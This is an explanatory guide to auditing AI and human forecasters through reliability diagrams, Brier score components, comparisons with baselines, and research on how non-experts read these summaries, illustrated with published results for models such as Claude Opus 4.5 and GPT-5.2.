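Some charts add a line halfway between the diagonal and the base-rate line. DKRZ's *RelDiag*, a guide to climate forecasting software, calls a chart with such extra lines an attributes diagram. A point improves the forecaster's score relative to the base rate only if it is closer to the diagonal than to the base-rate line. At a stated 95%, the halfway mark is 67.5%, and C's events happened 70% of the time. At a stated 5%, the mark is 22.5%, and C's events happened 20% of the time. Both points are slightly closer to the diagonal, so both improve C's score.

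### A chart from a real AI

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) gives the figures needed to draw this chart for Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model. Opus 4.5 answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, 121 of which settled as yes.

| Average stated probability | Events that happened | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 36 |
| 15% | 19% | 32 |
| 25% | 33% | 42 |
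| 36% | 35% | 31 |
| 44% | 33% | 36 |
| 57% | 35% | 34 |
| 64% | 72% | 29 |
| 75% | 54% | 24 |
| 85% | 69% | 16 |
| 95% | 70% | 20 |

The first and last rows closely resemble C's. Events that the model gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time, and those it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time. These rows support Nel's conclusion that the model was overconfident.

The split shows that the model's larger weakness was in sorting likely events from unlikely ones, which Nel doesn't discuss. With these groups, the calibration error is 0.020, the resolution is 0.034 and the uncertainty is 0.241, giving the published Brier score of 0.227. Correcting every group perfectly would have improved the score only to 0.207. In four groups containing almost half of the questions, the model's average probabilities ranged from 25% to 57%, but about a third of the events in each group happened.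 These groups form a nearly flat line on the chart, and a client would have gained very little from knowing whether the model had given a probability of 25% or 57%.

A seller who won't release individual forecasts may still agree to provide a table like this. Li and colleagues published all three parts of the score for Claude's forecasts on Polymarket, so it is reasonable to ask a company for the same.

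### Misreading the chart

An overconfident forecaster's points lie below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, as C's do. A line through them is therefore flatter than the diagonal, while an underconfident forecaster's line is steeper. If every point lies below the diagonal, the forecaster expects too many events to happen, which is a different fault. Even specialists can mix up the directions. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues describe the same two solar flare forecasts as overpredicting in one passage and underpredicting in another. The first description matches their chart, where the points lie below the diagonal.

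Charts also differ in what the horizontal axis shows. In some, including the sketch, it shows the forecast chance that the event will happen. In others, it shows how confident the forecaster is in its own answer, whether yes or no, and the vertical axis shows how often its answers were right. On a chart of the second kind, C would have a single point, at 95% across and 76% up, and overconfidence would always appear below the diagonal.

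Confusing the probability of a yes with a forecaster's confidence in its own answer can ruin an analysis. Nel asked each model for the probability of a yes and reported that GPT-5.2 was the worst calibrated of the five tested. The events to which it supposedly gave about 96% happened only 34% of the time. But GPT-5.2 answered no to 231 of the 300 questions, and only one of its probabilities was below 50%. It seems to have given its confidence in its own answers, so that a confident no was recorded as a near-certain yes. Nel also reports that about 28% of its answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong, so it was still overconfident, but by much less than the gap between 96% and 34%. An auditor can catch this mistake by reading a few rows in which the forecaster's answer was no.

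The choice of groups also affects the chart. Most forecasters use many different probabilities, so someone has to decide where each group begins and ends. For the corrected rain forecasts from Niamey, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan found that using nine, ten or eleven equally wide groups gave drastically different charts. Their 2023 article with Peter Vogel quotes a warning that this freedom "enables the analyst to fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)".

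Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each group can help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) shows one model that looks well calibrated with groups of equal size and poorly calibrated with groups that cover equal probability ranges. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan add that equal-sized groups become unstable when many forecasts share the same value at a boundary, which is likely to affect any AI that favours round numbers. It helps to choose the groups before looking at the outcomes, then try a second grouping and distrust any feature that disappears under it.

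Very wide groups hide errors, because forecasts that are too high can cancel out forecasts that are too low. Such groups can also stop the three parts of the Brier score from adding up to the full score. Siegert explains that the usual method treats every forecast in a group as if it were the group's average, which changes the score slightly. Using differences between scores, as in the calculation for C, avoids the mismatch.

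Narrow groups have the opposite problem, since a few lucky or unlucky outcomes can move a point a long way. In Nel's table, events that the model gave about 64% happened more often than those it gave about 75%. There were only 29 questions in one group and 24 in the other, so luck is a simpler explanation than the model being worse at judging the second group. A reader shouldn't interpret every zigzag in a line that joins such points.

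A chart should also show the number of forecasts behind each point. Xenopoulos and colleagues point out that two charts can look identical even though the forecasters have very different calibration errors. Claude's two outermost points are almost in the same places as C's, but they represent only 56 of Claude's 300 forecasts, compared with all of C's. This is one reason Claude's calibration error was about half of C's.

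Without counts of the forecasts made at each probability, a reader can't tell how often a forecaster gives high or low ones. *Skill and reliability of seasonal forecasts for the Chinese energy sector* (Bett, Thornton and colleagues, 2018) puts a chart of these counts beside each reliability diagram. For unusually strong or weak winter winds over the South China Sea, the charts showed that the system very rarely gave high probabilities. The points at that end of the diagram were therefore poor evidence of how well such forecasts would perform.

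### Technical improvements to the chart

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars, which help readers judge whether luck could explain a point's distance from the diagonal. A computer uses the stated probabilities to generate random outcomes many times and records how much the observed frequencies vary. The bar for each group covers most of the simulated frequencies. If 95% had been the right probability for C's 40 forecasts in this group, C would have had about a 95% chance of missing at most four. It missed 12, so its point is well outside any reasonable bar.

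Some charts instead use confidence bands, which look similar to consistency bars but are drawn around the forecaster's observed frequencies rather than the diagonal. The reader therefore checks whether the diagonal is inside the band, instead of whether the points are inside the bars. Both methods usually assume that the questions are independent, so they understate how much luck can affect the results when many outcomes depend on the same event.

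Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan developed the CORP method so that the analyst doesn't choose the groups. It assumes that events should happen at least as often when the forecaster states a higher probability. The computer sorts the forecasts by probability, merges neighbours that break this rule, and uses their combined frequency. It repeats this until no violations remain. In Nel's table, it would merge the groups at 64% and 75%, because 72% of events happened in the first and 54% in the second. Merging them removes the zigzag and gives a combined frequency of 64%, or 34 of 53 events.

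The CORP method's main benefit for a lay reader is that two analysts with the same record will get the same chart, and a seller can't choose flattering boundaries. The parts of the score also always add up. On the invented record, CORP gives the same results as Murphy's split. If B's probabilities were swapped, CORP would handle them more sensibly than Murphy's split, merging both groups and giving B a resolution of zero. But CORP needs special software, which is free, and its groups still come from the outcomes, so a correction still has to be tested on new questions.

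When there are many forecasters to compare, reading a separate reliability diagram for each becomes tedious. A chart of miscalibration against discrimination shows each forecaster as one point, with calibration error on the horizontal axis and discrimination (resolution) on the vertical axis. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) gives simple rules for reading it. Points further left have better calibration, and higher points have better discrimination. Diagonal lines connect points with the same overall score, and scores improve towards the top left. A would be in the bottom left corner, B directly above it, and C level with B but further right.

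Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues used this kind of chart to compare forecasts of solar flares. South Korea's space weather agency had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a system from Trinity College Dublin. The Dublin system was further right on the chart because its calibration error was larger (0.034 compared with 0.007), but it was also higher because its resolution was better (0.052 compared with 0.035). With calibration errors removed, the Dublin system would have scored about 0.16 and the Korean system about 0.18. A client who could correct the forecasts might reasonably choose Dublin's, but one who had to use them unchanged would do better with the Korean agency's.

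### Which part matters more to a client

Yates complained in 1982 that research concentrated on calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities. He regarded the ability to distinguish occasions when an event will happen from those when it won't as central to forecasting skill. This ability is also harder to supply than calibration, because a client can correct miscalibrated forecasts but can't add information the forecaster never had.

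*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible "subject to calibration". A forecast of a yes-or-no event is sharp if it is close to 0% or 100%. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can increase it just by exaggerating. C is sharper than B, but under this rule that doesn't count in its favor because C isn't calibrated. A and B are both calibrated, and B ranks higher because it is sharper.

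Both approaches therefore rank B above A, and they disagree mainly about C. C's value depends on whether the client can correct it and on what the client does with the probabilities. Suppose that each event would cost the client $100,000, but that the client can buy a precaution beforehand that always prevents the loss. It makes sense to buy it when the event's probability is higher than the precaution's cost divided by $100,000. Here is the total cost over the 100 questions for a client who takes each forecaster's probabilities at face value:

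| Cost of each precaution | Client buys it above | Following A | Following B | Following C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| $50,000 | 50% | $4.0 million | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| $80,000 | 80% | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.4 million |

When the precaution costs $50,000, C's exaggeration does no harm, because it never moves a forecast across the 50% threshold. B and C each save the client $800,000 compared with A. With the cheap precaution, C's client wrongly ignores the 5% forecasts and pays for 12 losses. With the expensive precaution, C's client buys 40 precautions that aren't worth the money. In these two cases the client would have been better off with A, even though C has the better Brier score.

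Loveday and colleagues recommend judging forecasts at the thresholds that matter to users. For example, a city might cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm is above 60%. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, which is a sensible default for a seller with many clients. A client that knows its threshold can draw up a table like this one and give the result more weight than a small difference in Brier scores.

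Someone who only needs to rank events, such as an inspector with time to visit ten factories out of 100, can ignore calibration. Correcting C's probabilities wouldn't change their order, so the inspector would visit the same factories. An insurer setting prices needs the probabilities themselves to be right, because miscalibration would cost it money on every policy.

Calibration also matters when a client already has a good forecast from another source. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with prediction markets, shows that an AI can beat a well-calibrated market only if its advantage in resolution is larger than its calibration error. If a calibrated market had a resolution of 0.030 on the invented questions, half of C's, it would score 0.210 and still beat C's 0.2185. If C's calibration error were corrected, C would easily beat the market.

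*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a language model trained on different scoring rules. Among versions whose Brier scores improved by similar amounts, some removed a systematic bias and others used more information about the outcomes. The version trained on the Brier score was among those that gained most from using more information. When a seller announces that a new version has a better Brier score, the client should ask whether calibration or resolution improved. If only calibration improved, a client who was already correcting the old version's probabilities may gain very little from the new one.

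## Which summaries non-experts understand

An auditor who has calculated these measures usually has to explain them to someone else, such as a committee deciding whether to buy the forecasts. Researchers have tested how people read single probabilities, charts of uncertainty and tables of errors, and occasionally ratings of a forecast's past performance. But a short search of research databases and the web found no experiment in which lay people interpreted a forecaster's reliability diagram or the three parts of its Brier score, though one may exist. Without such an experiment, claims that lay readers find these summaries easy or hard rest on experience or on studies of something else.

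### A single probability

People often misunderstand what a percentage refers to. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* (Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin, 2015) cites studies in which people took a 70% chance of rain tomorrow to mean that it would rain for 70% of the day. It actually means that it rains on 70% of days like tomorrow. Someone who makes this mistake may still decide sensibly whether to carry an umbrella, but they would audit the forecast incorrectly. Expecting rain for most of the day, they would mark the forecast wrong if there was only a single shower.

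*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found that people reading election forecasts also confuse a candidate's chance of winning with the candidate's share of the vote. A candidate expected to get only 52% of the vote can have an 85% chance of winning. Clients of an AI forecaster could make the same mistake whenever a question involves an amount, for example by reading a 70% chance that a port reopens as a forecast that it will handle 70% of its usual traffic. Repeating the whole event next to the number, including the deadline, should make this misreading less likely.

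The wording also needs to match the decision. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes an experiment by Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington in which people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when shown the chance of winds above 20 knots, and far more when shown the chance of winds below 20 knots, although either figure gives the other by subtraction. Matching the wording to the task mattered much more than whether the forecast was a percentage or a frequency.

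Restating a low probability as the chance that the event won't happen helps an auditor compare how bold forecasters are, but a client deciding whether to guard against the event should see the chance that it will happen.

Neither percentages nor frequencies are clearly better for presenting a single forecast. Raftery reports that Joslyn and Nichols found people understood a weather forecast better as a 10% chance than as 1 time in 10, contrary to earlier research. Frequencies worked better in the skin cancer study by Cao and colleagues, but that study measured how people relied on an AI, not whether they understood the number.

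Raftery is optimistic overall. In several of the experiments, calibrated probabilities improved people's weather decisions and increased their trust in the forecasts. He helped build the public forecasting website that the group did this research for, so he isn't a neutral reviewer. But the results contradict the common belief that ordinary people can't use probabilities at all.

People can also repeat a probability correctly and then act on a different one. Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024, *In Dice We Trust*) say that readers of election forecasts tend to push a win probability towards 0% or 100%, for example by treating a 71% chance as a sure thing. To counter this, they showed some participants a forecast about twice as spread out as the model's own, with a note explaining why. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also adjusts some probabilities before showing them to people,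 in experiments on rain and loan approval. Its adjustment is based on prospect theory, which holds that people choosing between risks treat very likely events as less likely than they are. It therefore raises high probabilities, while Yang's adjustment lowers them.

It isn't clear which correction would suit readers of an AI's forecasts. Either one would complicate an audit, because adjusted probabilities can look miscalibrated even if the originals were perfectly calibrated. An auditor should ask whether the seller adjusts probabilities for display and, if so, get both the original and adjusted versions.

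### Forecasts shown beside their outcomes

Yang and colleagues also tested whether people trust a forecaster more if they can see each outcome marked on the forecast. Their three experiments had 498 participants, who each followed ten invented American presidential elections. Before each election, a forecasting website gave one candidate's chance of winning. Participants then learned the result, rated how accurate, reliable and trustworthy the website was, and chose which version to use next time. The versions showed the forecast as shaded intervals, a short text, a chart of 100 dots or an animation of falling balls.

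In the experiment, marking the outcome on the forecast had little or no average effect on trust. The researchers call this technique "visual calibration", but one election can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. The experiment also measured trust rather than understanding, so it is weak evidence about how people would read a reliability diagram.

Participants' trust in the website depended substantially on whether the favourite won and on their own party loyalties. Every participant saw the favourite lose two of the ten elections. The chances of winning were spread evenly from 5% to 95%, so perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce 2.5 upsets on average. Two upsets were therefore no reason to trust the website less. If people react to each result as it comes, they will tend to lose trust in even a calibrated forecaster after ordinary misses, which is a good reason to give them a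 summary of the whole record.

Participants trusted the text and dot displays considerably more than the interval and animated displays, although all four showed the same forecasts. The text gave a candidate's chance as a count, such as winning in 85 of 100 outcomes. A seller could therefore gain trust by redesigning a chart without improving the forecasts.

### Tables and charts of errors

Researchers have also studied how people read the errors of classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, such as scans that show cancer and scans that don't. For *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* (2018), Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman interviewed 18 people while they worked through 15 tasks. Six were machine learning practitioners, six had a mathematical background and six had neither. Each person used one of three displays. The first was a confusion matrix,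 a table that counts how often the program put each kind of item into each category. The second was an ROC curve, which compares correct alarms with false ones at different thresholds. The third was a bar chart of raw counts that the researchers had designed.

Twelve of the 18 participants, including some of the machine learning practitioners, had trouble with terms such as "false positive". Ten had trouble with the direction of errors, for example confusing healthy scans marked as cancer with cancers marked as healthy. All but one of the people who used the confusion matrix made this mistake. All but one of those who used the ROC curve had to keep rereading the formulas, and some mistook its rates for numbers of errors. Some also didn't notice that the curve left out information they needed, even on a task that was impossible without it.

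People found the bars easier and rarely answered wrongly once they were used to them. Only two people from each background tried each display, and the researchers were testing their own design, so the comparison needs repeating on a larger scale. The mistakes are still informative because people with very different training made them. One practitioner said that "Clients only ask for accuracy" but could not recall the formula for it.

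Health professionals have used measures like these for decades, but the evidence about how well they understand them is patchy. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* reviews 24 studies, most of them about the rates at which a medical test gives right or false results. Only one covered ROC curves, and it relied on doctors' own reports of their understanding instead of testing it. The area under an ROC curve is also a common measure of how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones.

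A reader of a forecasting record could make the same mistake about direction. If an auditor reports that 28 of the 40 events C called 95% likely happened, a reader might conclude that C gave 95% to 28 of the 40 events that happened. In the invented record both statements are true, but only by coincidence. In Nel's table for Claude Opus 4.5, 70% of the events in the top group happened (about 14 of 20), but those 14 were only 12% of the 121 events that happened in the whole record. A sentence about calibration should therefore begin with what the forecaster said and end with what happened.

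### Ratings of past performance

Many forecast users never receive a track record. Taylor and colleagues surveyed 50 people from European organisations interested in long-range climate forecasts, 32 of whom worked for organisations that already received them. Most of those 32 said they got no information about how well earlier forecasts had matched the climate that followed. Nearly half of the people without this information wanted it. Although the respondents were highly educated, those who received seasonal forecasts rated them only 2.8 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.3 for usefulness.

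In *Communicating uncertainty in climate forecasts*, Taylor and Dessai (2017) tested how well people understand a forecast's past performance, which is closer to an auditor's problem than what the other experiments tested. They ran two online experiments, with 264 and 56 decision makers in fields that depend on the climate. Each format showed a forecast for Ethiopia, where the forecasting system had done relatively well, and one for the Iberian Peninsula, where it had done less well. Each forecast came with a measure of its skill, meaning how it had performed compared with using historical averages. They measured participants' understanding separately from which formats they liked.

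Describing forecasting skill in categories as well as numbers helped people understand it, especially those with less statistical experience. People tended to prefer familiar formats, but these were not the ones they understood best. Tables tended to work better than charts for showing how likely each outcome was.

People who understood the skill rating did not always act on it. *Validating Communication* (Taylor and Dessai, 2016), an earlier summary of the same experiments, reports that some participants correctly recognised a forecast as worse than historical averages but still let its probabilities influence their expectations. The researchers therefore recommend that providers show such forecasts only on request. Similarly, a firm could withhold a new AI forecaster's probabilities from decision makers until the forecaster has passed an audit.

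These summaries don't report how large the effects were. The researchers gave statistical experts and novices different sets of formats, so we can't tell how novices would have coped with the more technical charts.

De Carvalho (2020), in *Mental models of seasonal forecasting outputs among experts and decision-makers*, found similar trouble in interviews with four experts and ten users in South Africa. The two groups differed especially on skill maps, which show how well the forecasts perform in different places. The experts also disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the forecasts.

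*Interpretability, credibility, and usability of hospital-specific template matching* compared two ways of reporting whether a hospital's death rate was unusual. One used a standard statistical model, and the other, template matching, compared the hospital with others that had treated similar patients. Respondents correctly interpreted 82% of the template matching reports and 57% of the standard ones.

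| Hospital's true position | Correct with matching | Correct with standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate below average | 97% | 89% |
| Average | 74% | 32% |
| Slightly high, but still counted as average | 58% | 23% |
| Above average | 94% | 88% |

With both methods, respondents did well when a hospital really was unusual and much worse when it wasn't. They seemed to see differences that the evidence didn't support. Reports about AI forecasters could easily have the same effect, because the scores of two good systems will often differ by no more than luck could explain. Auditors who find no clear difference between two forecasters should state that in words, rather than leave readers to infer it from the scores.

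Respondents' confidence in their answers did not predict whether they were right, and neither did their self-rated statistical knowledge. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) reports a similar result from two surveys, of 147 and 349 participants, about rules for treating groups of people equally. Self-rated expertise in machine learning was unrelated to comprehension, although very few participants called themselves experts. An auditor who asks a committee whether everyone has understood the report will therefore learn very little. It is better to ask one member how many of C's next 100 forecasts of 95% will probably come true.

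### Summaries that only specialists have tried

Designers of forecasting charts and scores have mostly relied on their own experience of what people understand. Xenopoulos and colleagues designed their reliability diagram software after interviewing four machine learning practitioners who already used such diagrams, then evaluated it with data scientists who routinely analyse calibration. One of the practitioners thought the diagrams were "generally easy to explain" to people without technical training, but all four mostly used them in material for technical colleagues.

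In the forum discussion *Simple Forecasting Metrics?*, one contributor summed up Metaculus's calibration chart in a single sentence, saying that events Metaculus gives an 80% chance happen about 82% of the time. But another complained of needing three to five sentences to explain a calibration chart to a policymaker. Both opinions may be right, since a chart can be easy to explain and still hard to read without the explanation.

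Nobody has published a test of how well readers understand the Brier Index, either. Kučinskas and colleagues argue for it partly because, "in our experience", decision makers find it odd that lower Brier scores are better. That seems plausible, and they expect the index to be easier to understand. But readers may still mistake it for a hit rate, and without a test nobody can say whether it reduces confusion overall.

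Specialists' expectations about charts are worth testing. In 2024, the economist Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts, which show a forecast as a band that widens into the future. *Anchors aweigh*, a paper published by the Bank, then tested fan charts and several alternatives on experts and British households. The alternatives included plain ranges, dot plots and dials like a car's speedometer. Fan charts did best overall, both in how usable people found them and in how accurately people read them. (Bernanke may have had other reasons for his advice, and a fan chart suits a quantity such as inflation better than a yes-or-no question.)

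Some evidence suggests that people can learn from summaries of their own forecasts. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found that forecasters' calibration improved after they received feedback on it, while learning only the outcomes did little. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's performance improved their calibration, while teaching them about the subject improved their ability to tell cases apart. This fits the view that poor calibration is the easier fault to correct. But the participants were improving their own judgments, often over several sessions, whereas a committee reads someone else's record once.

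*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes another kind of training. Its 300 participants judged the chance that an image showed a blast, a type of immature blood cell. They practised first with the right answers and then with an AI's predictions, before taking a test without help. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. Participants' calibration and resolution clearly improved only in the group that had seen the original probabilities, so better-calibrated predictions aren't necessarily better teaching material. This experiment didn't ask anyone to read a calibration chart either.

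Participants in the final test could win a $4 bonus, with a probability of one minus their Brier score. Someone who always said 50% would have had a 75% chance of winning and earned $3 on average, while someone as good as B would have averaged $3.28. People can be paid by a Brier score without understanding it, and a difference of 28 cents gives them little reason to learn how it works.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

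A fairly cheap study could test whether lay readers understand reliability diagrams. The participants should be people who buy or use forecasts, such as managers and officials. Each would see the records of Forecasters B and C in one of three randomly chosen formats: a reliability diagram, the same diagram with a five-sentence explanation, or the same numbers written out in sentences. All three contain the same information, so any difference in the answers would come from the format.

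The questions would need right answers:

- Of the next 100 events that C calls 95% likely, about how many will happen? (About 70.)
- Which forecaster is better at separating likely events from unlikely ones? (Neither.)
- C gives a 95% chance to an event that would cost you $100,000. A precaution that always prevents it costs $80,000. Should you buy it? (No, because such events happen only about 70% of the time.)
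- Will C do equally well on a subject that isn't in the record? (The record can't show this.)

The last question tests whether people notice missing information, which some users of the ROC curve failed to do. Participants would then see a new 95% forecast from C and estimate the event's chance themselves. Someone who answered 70 to the first question and now says 95% has understood the record but not used it, like some of Taylor and Dessai's participants.

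With about 170 people in each of three groups, or 510 in total, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% in one group to 65% in another. If the sentences did better than both diagrams, auditors should put sentences first and leave the chart for specialists. If the explained diagram did equally well, it would often be the better choice, because it can show ten groups of forecasts at once and few people will read ten sentences. A fourth group could see the three parts of the Brier score and answer only the question about separating events, since those parts don't show how often C's 95% forecasts come true.

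### Wording a summary

Until someone runs such an experiment, counts in plain sentences are probably the safest choice. They avoid technical terms and show how many forecasts there were, and raw counts helped readers in the small study of classifier errors. Here is how an auditor might describe Forecaster C:

| Measure | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Of 40 events it called 95% likely, 28 happened. Of 60 events it called 5% likely, 12 happened. |
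| Resolution | Events it thought likely happened 70% of the time, and events it thought unlikely happened 20% of the time. |
| Hit rate | It leaned the right way on 76 of 100 questions. Answering no every time would have been right on 60. |
| Brier score | It scored 0.2185. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. |
| Brier Index | It scored 53.3 points. Higher is better, 100 is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 50. |

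This report gives the index in points instead of as a percentage so that fewer readers will mistake it for a hit rate. Nobody seems to have tested this change, or the other wordings, on readers.

The next table lists the misreadings to watch for when presenting each summary. Where the last column is marked "none found", the misreading comes from a specialist's warning or is a guess based on similar misreadings.

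| Summary | Question it answers | Likeliest misreading | Tests on lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | How likely is this event? | An amount, such as a share of the day or of the vote | Several, mostly on weather and elections |
| Hit rate | How often was the forecast on the right side of 50%? | Proof that the stated probabilities are right | None found for forecasters; a small study of classifier errors is related |
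| Brier score | How close were the probabilities to the outcomes? | Higher is better, or 0.18 means 18% of forecasts were wrong | None found |
| Brier Index | The same, on a scale where higher is better | The percentage of forecasts that were right | None found |
| Counts for each stated probability | Do events happen as often as the forecaster says? | The share of all the events that happened, instead of the share of the forecasts | None found for forecasters; raw counts helped in the classifier study |
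| Reliability diagram | The same, as a chart | A higher point means a better forecaster | None found |
| Calibration error ("reliability") | How far are the probabilities from the observed frequencies? | Higher reliability is better | None found |
| Resolution | Do the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones? | The number of questions that have been settled | None found |
| Rating against a simple forecast | Does the forecaster beat historical averages? | A real difference where there is none | Climate forecasts, with hospital ratings as a related case |

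## Comparing the forecaster with the right baseline

A Brier score means little until the auditor compares it with another forecaster's, and published figures are a poor source for that comparison. Kučinskas and colleagues gave the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench as 0.086 in March 2026. Nel, citing a 2015 book by Tetlock and Gardner, reports that superforecasters typically score between 0.15 and 0.20. If a company's product scores 0.12, the company could cite Nel's range to claim that it beats superforecasters, and a rival could cite the ForecastBench score to claim that it loses to them.

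The two figures come from different questions, and ForecastBench adjusts its scores for difficulty. The figures may also be on different scales. The tournaments in which researchers first identified superforecasters used Brier's original formula, which doubles the score on yes-or-no questions. If Nel's range comes from those tournaments, halving it to 0.075 to 0.10 puts it on the smaller scale and removes most of the difference between the two figures. In either case, a fair comparison for a product uses a baseline on the same questions, with forecasts from the same dates.

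### Skill scores

A skill score is the fraction by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the baseline's:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 100%, one that matches the baseline gets 0%, and one that does worse gets a negative score. With Forecaster A as the baseline, B's skill score is 1 − 0.180/0.240, or 25%, and C's is 1 − 0.2185/0.240, or 9%.

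Because A always gives the base rate, the three parts of the Brier score give the same answers. The skill score against the base rate is resolution minus calibration error, divided by uncertainty. This is 0.060/0.240, or 25%, for B and 0.0215/0.240, or about 9%, for C. C's sorting of events would have given it a score of 25%, but exaggeration lowered that by 16 percentage points.

Other baselines give different results, including the hypothetical market that scored 0.210 on the same questions:

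| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | B's skill score | C's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 28% | 13% |
| Base rate (Forecaster A) | 0.240 | 25% | 9% |
| Market price | 0.210 | 14% | −4% |

C's seller could truthfully advertise a 13% improvement over guessing, although a client would have done better by reading the market prices for free. Changing the baseline can make both B and C look better or worse, but it can't put C ahead of B, because both scores are divided by the same number.

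In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues used the easiest of these baselines, which is always saying 50%. They wrote that superforecasters achieved 68% of the possible improvement over it, and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. Both figures are skill scores, calculated from Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101 respectively.

The baseline's probabilities can go in column G of the spreadsheet. For 100 questions, the formula is =1-SUMXMY2(E2:E101,F2:F101)/SUMXMY2(G2:G101,F2:F101), where SUMXMY2 adds up the squared differences between two columns.

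Calculating a skill score for each question and then averaging the scores is a mistake. If the market gave 99% to an event that happened and the forecaster gave 97%, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.0009, and the forecaster's skill score for that question is −800%, although both forecasts were excellent. The formula can also fail on short records. If none of the events happened, a baseline that uses the record's own base rate scores zero, and the formula divides by zero. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) uses the plain difference between two scores instead, because the ratio is unreliable in small samples. An auditor can easily report both the difference and the skill score.

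A strongly negative skill score is a good reason to look for errors in the data. Nel found that only one of five models, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the base rate, with a skill score of 6%, while GPT-5.2 scored −80%. Nel concluded that most of the models were worse than uninformed guessing. But the four models with negative scores gave correct yes-or-no answers 64% to 67% of the time, while their recorded probabilities were on the right side of 50% for only 41% to 52% of the questions. The apparent mix-up in GPT-5.2's data between confidence in its answer and the probability of a yes therefore probably affected the other three models too. All four negative scores are weak evidence about forecasting.

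### Choosing a baseline

The most useful baseline is whatever the client would rely on without the product. Here are five candidates, roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest:

| Baseline | How to get it | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | No work needed | Very little, if most events don't happen |
| Base rate | Count similar past events | The forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones |
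| Cheap general model | Put each question to a chatbot with web search on the same day | The specialised system adds something |
| Market price | Note the price when the forecast arrives | The forecaster knows something that traders don't |
| Skilled humans | Pay them to answer the same questions | The product could replace expensive work |

Always saying 50% is a weak baseline because most questions on forecasting sites settle as no. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions did. Someone who said 33% every time, without reading the questions, would have scored 0.221, a skill score of 12% against always saying 50%.

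The base rate is a better baseline, but A had an unfair advantage because it matched that rate exactly. An auditor can instead use the rate among similar past events. If those events had happened 30% of the time, the baseline would have scored 0.250 (the original 0.240 plus 0.010, the square of the 10-point error), and B's skill score would have been 28%. If the two baselines give very different skill scores, the auditor should report both.

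Comparing the forecaster with a cheap general model shows how much the seller's own work adds. Metaculus runs bots based on such models in its tournaments. Each bot searches the web, answers a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submits a combined forecast. The best of these bots came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, so the specialised systems have improved more. It still beat 94 of the 111 outside bots in spring 2026, though some ranked lower partly because they skipped questions. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised ones.

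Using a general model as the baseline costs little. Nel paid about $12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to answer 300 questions and $30 for GPT-5.2, or 4 and 10 cents a question, although neither searched the web. The model's settings matter more than its price. In Metaculus's tournament, a version of GPT-5.1 set to reason at length averaged 11.3 points per question, while the standard version averaged 4.6. If a seller compares a product only with a general model on its weakest setting, the product may still do worse than the same model on a stronger setting.

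Market prices are usually much harder to beat. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some very important areas, so a client interested in one of those areas can't assume that the price is well calibrated.

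The date of the price matters too. Dominus compared two sets of prices for 3,175 ForecastBench questions. Prices from the day the forecasts were due scored 0.0767, which was better than the 0.0843 for prices from ten days earlier. A forecaster could therefore beat the older prices just by copying the newer ones.

When a seller claims to beat humans, the auditor should ask which humans. ForecastBench also has forecasts from members of the public, and their median forecast ranked second on its leaderboard in 2024. A year later it had fallen to 22nd, while the superforecasters were still first, according to Bastani and colleagues. A product could then truthfully claim to beat humans even if it lost to the superforecasters.

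Metaculus's contest is a good model for a fair comparison with skilled people. Metaculus chose 99 of the bots' questions at random, with some limits for scheduling, and gave them to ten professionals with strong records on its site. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. This gave the bots slightly fresher news, but both sides answered the same questions.

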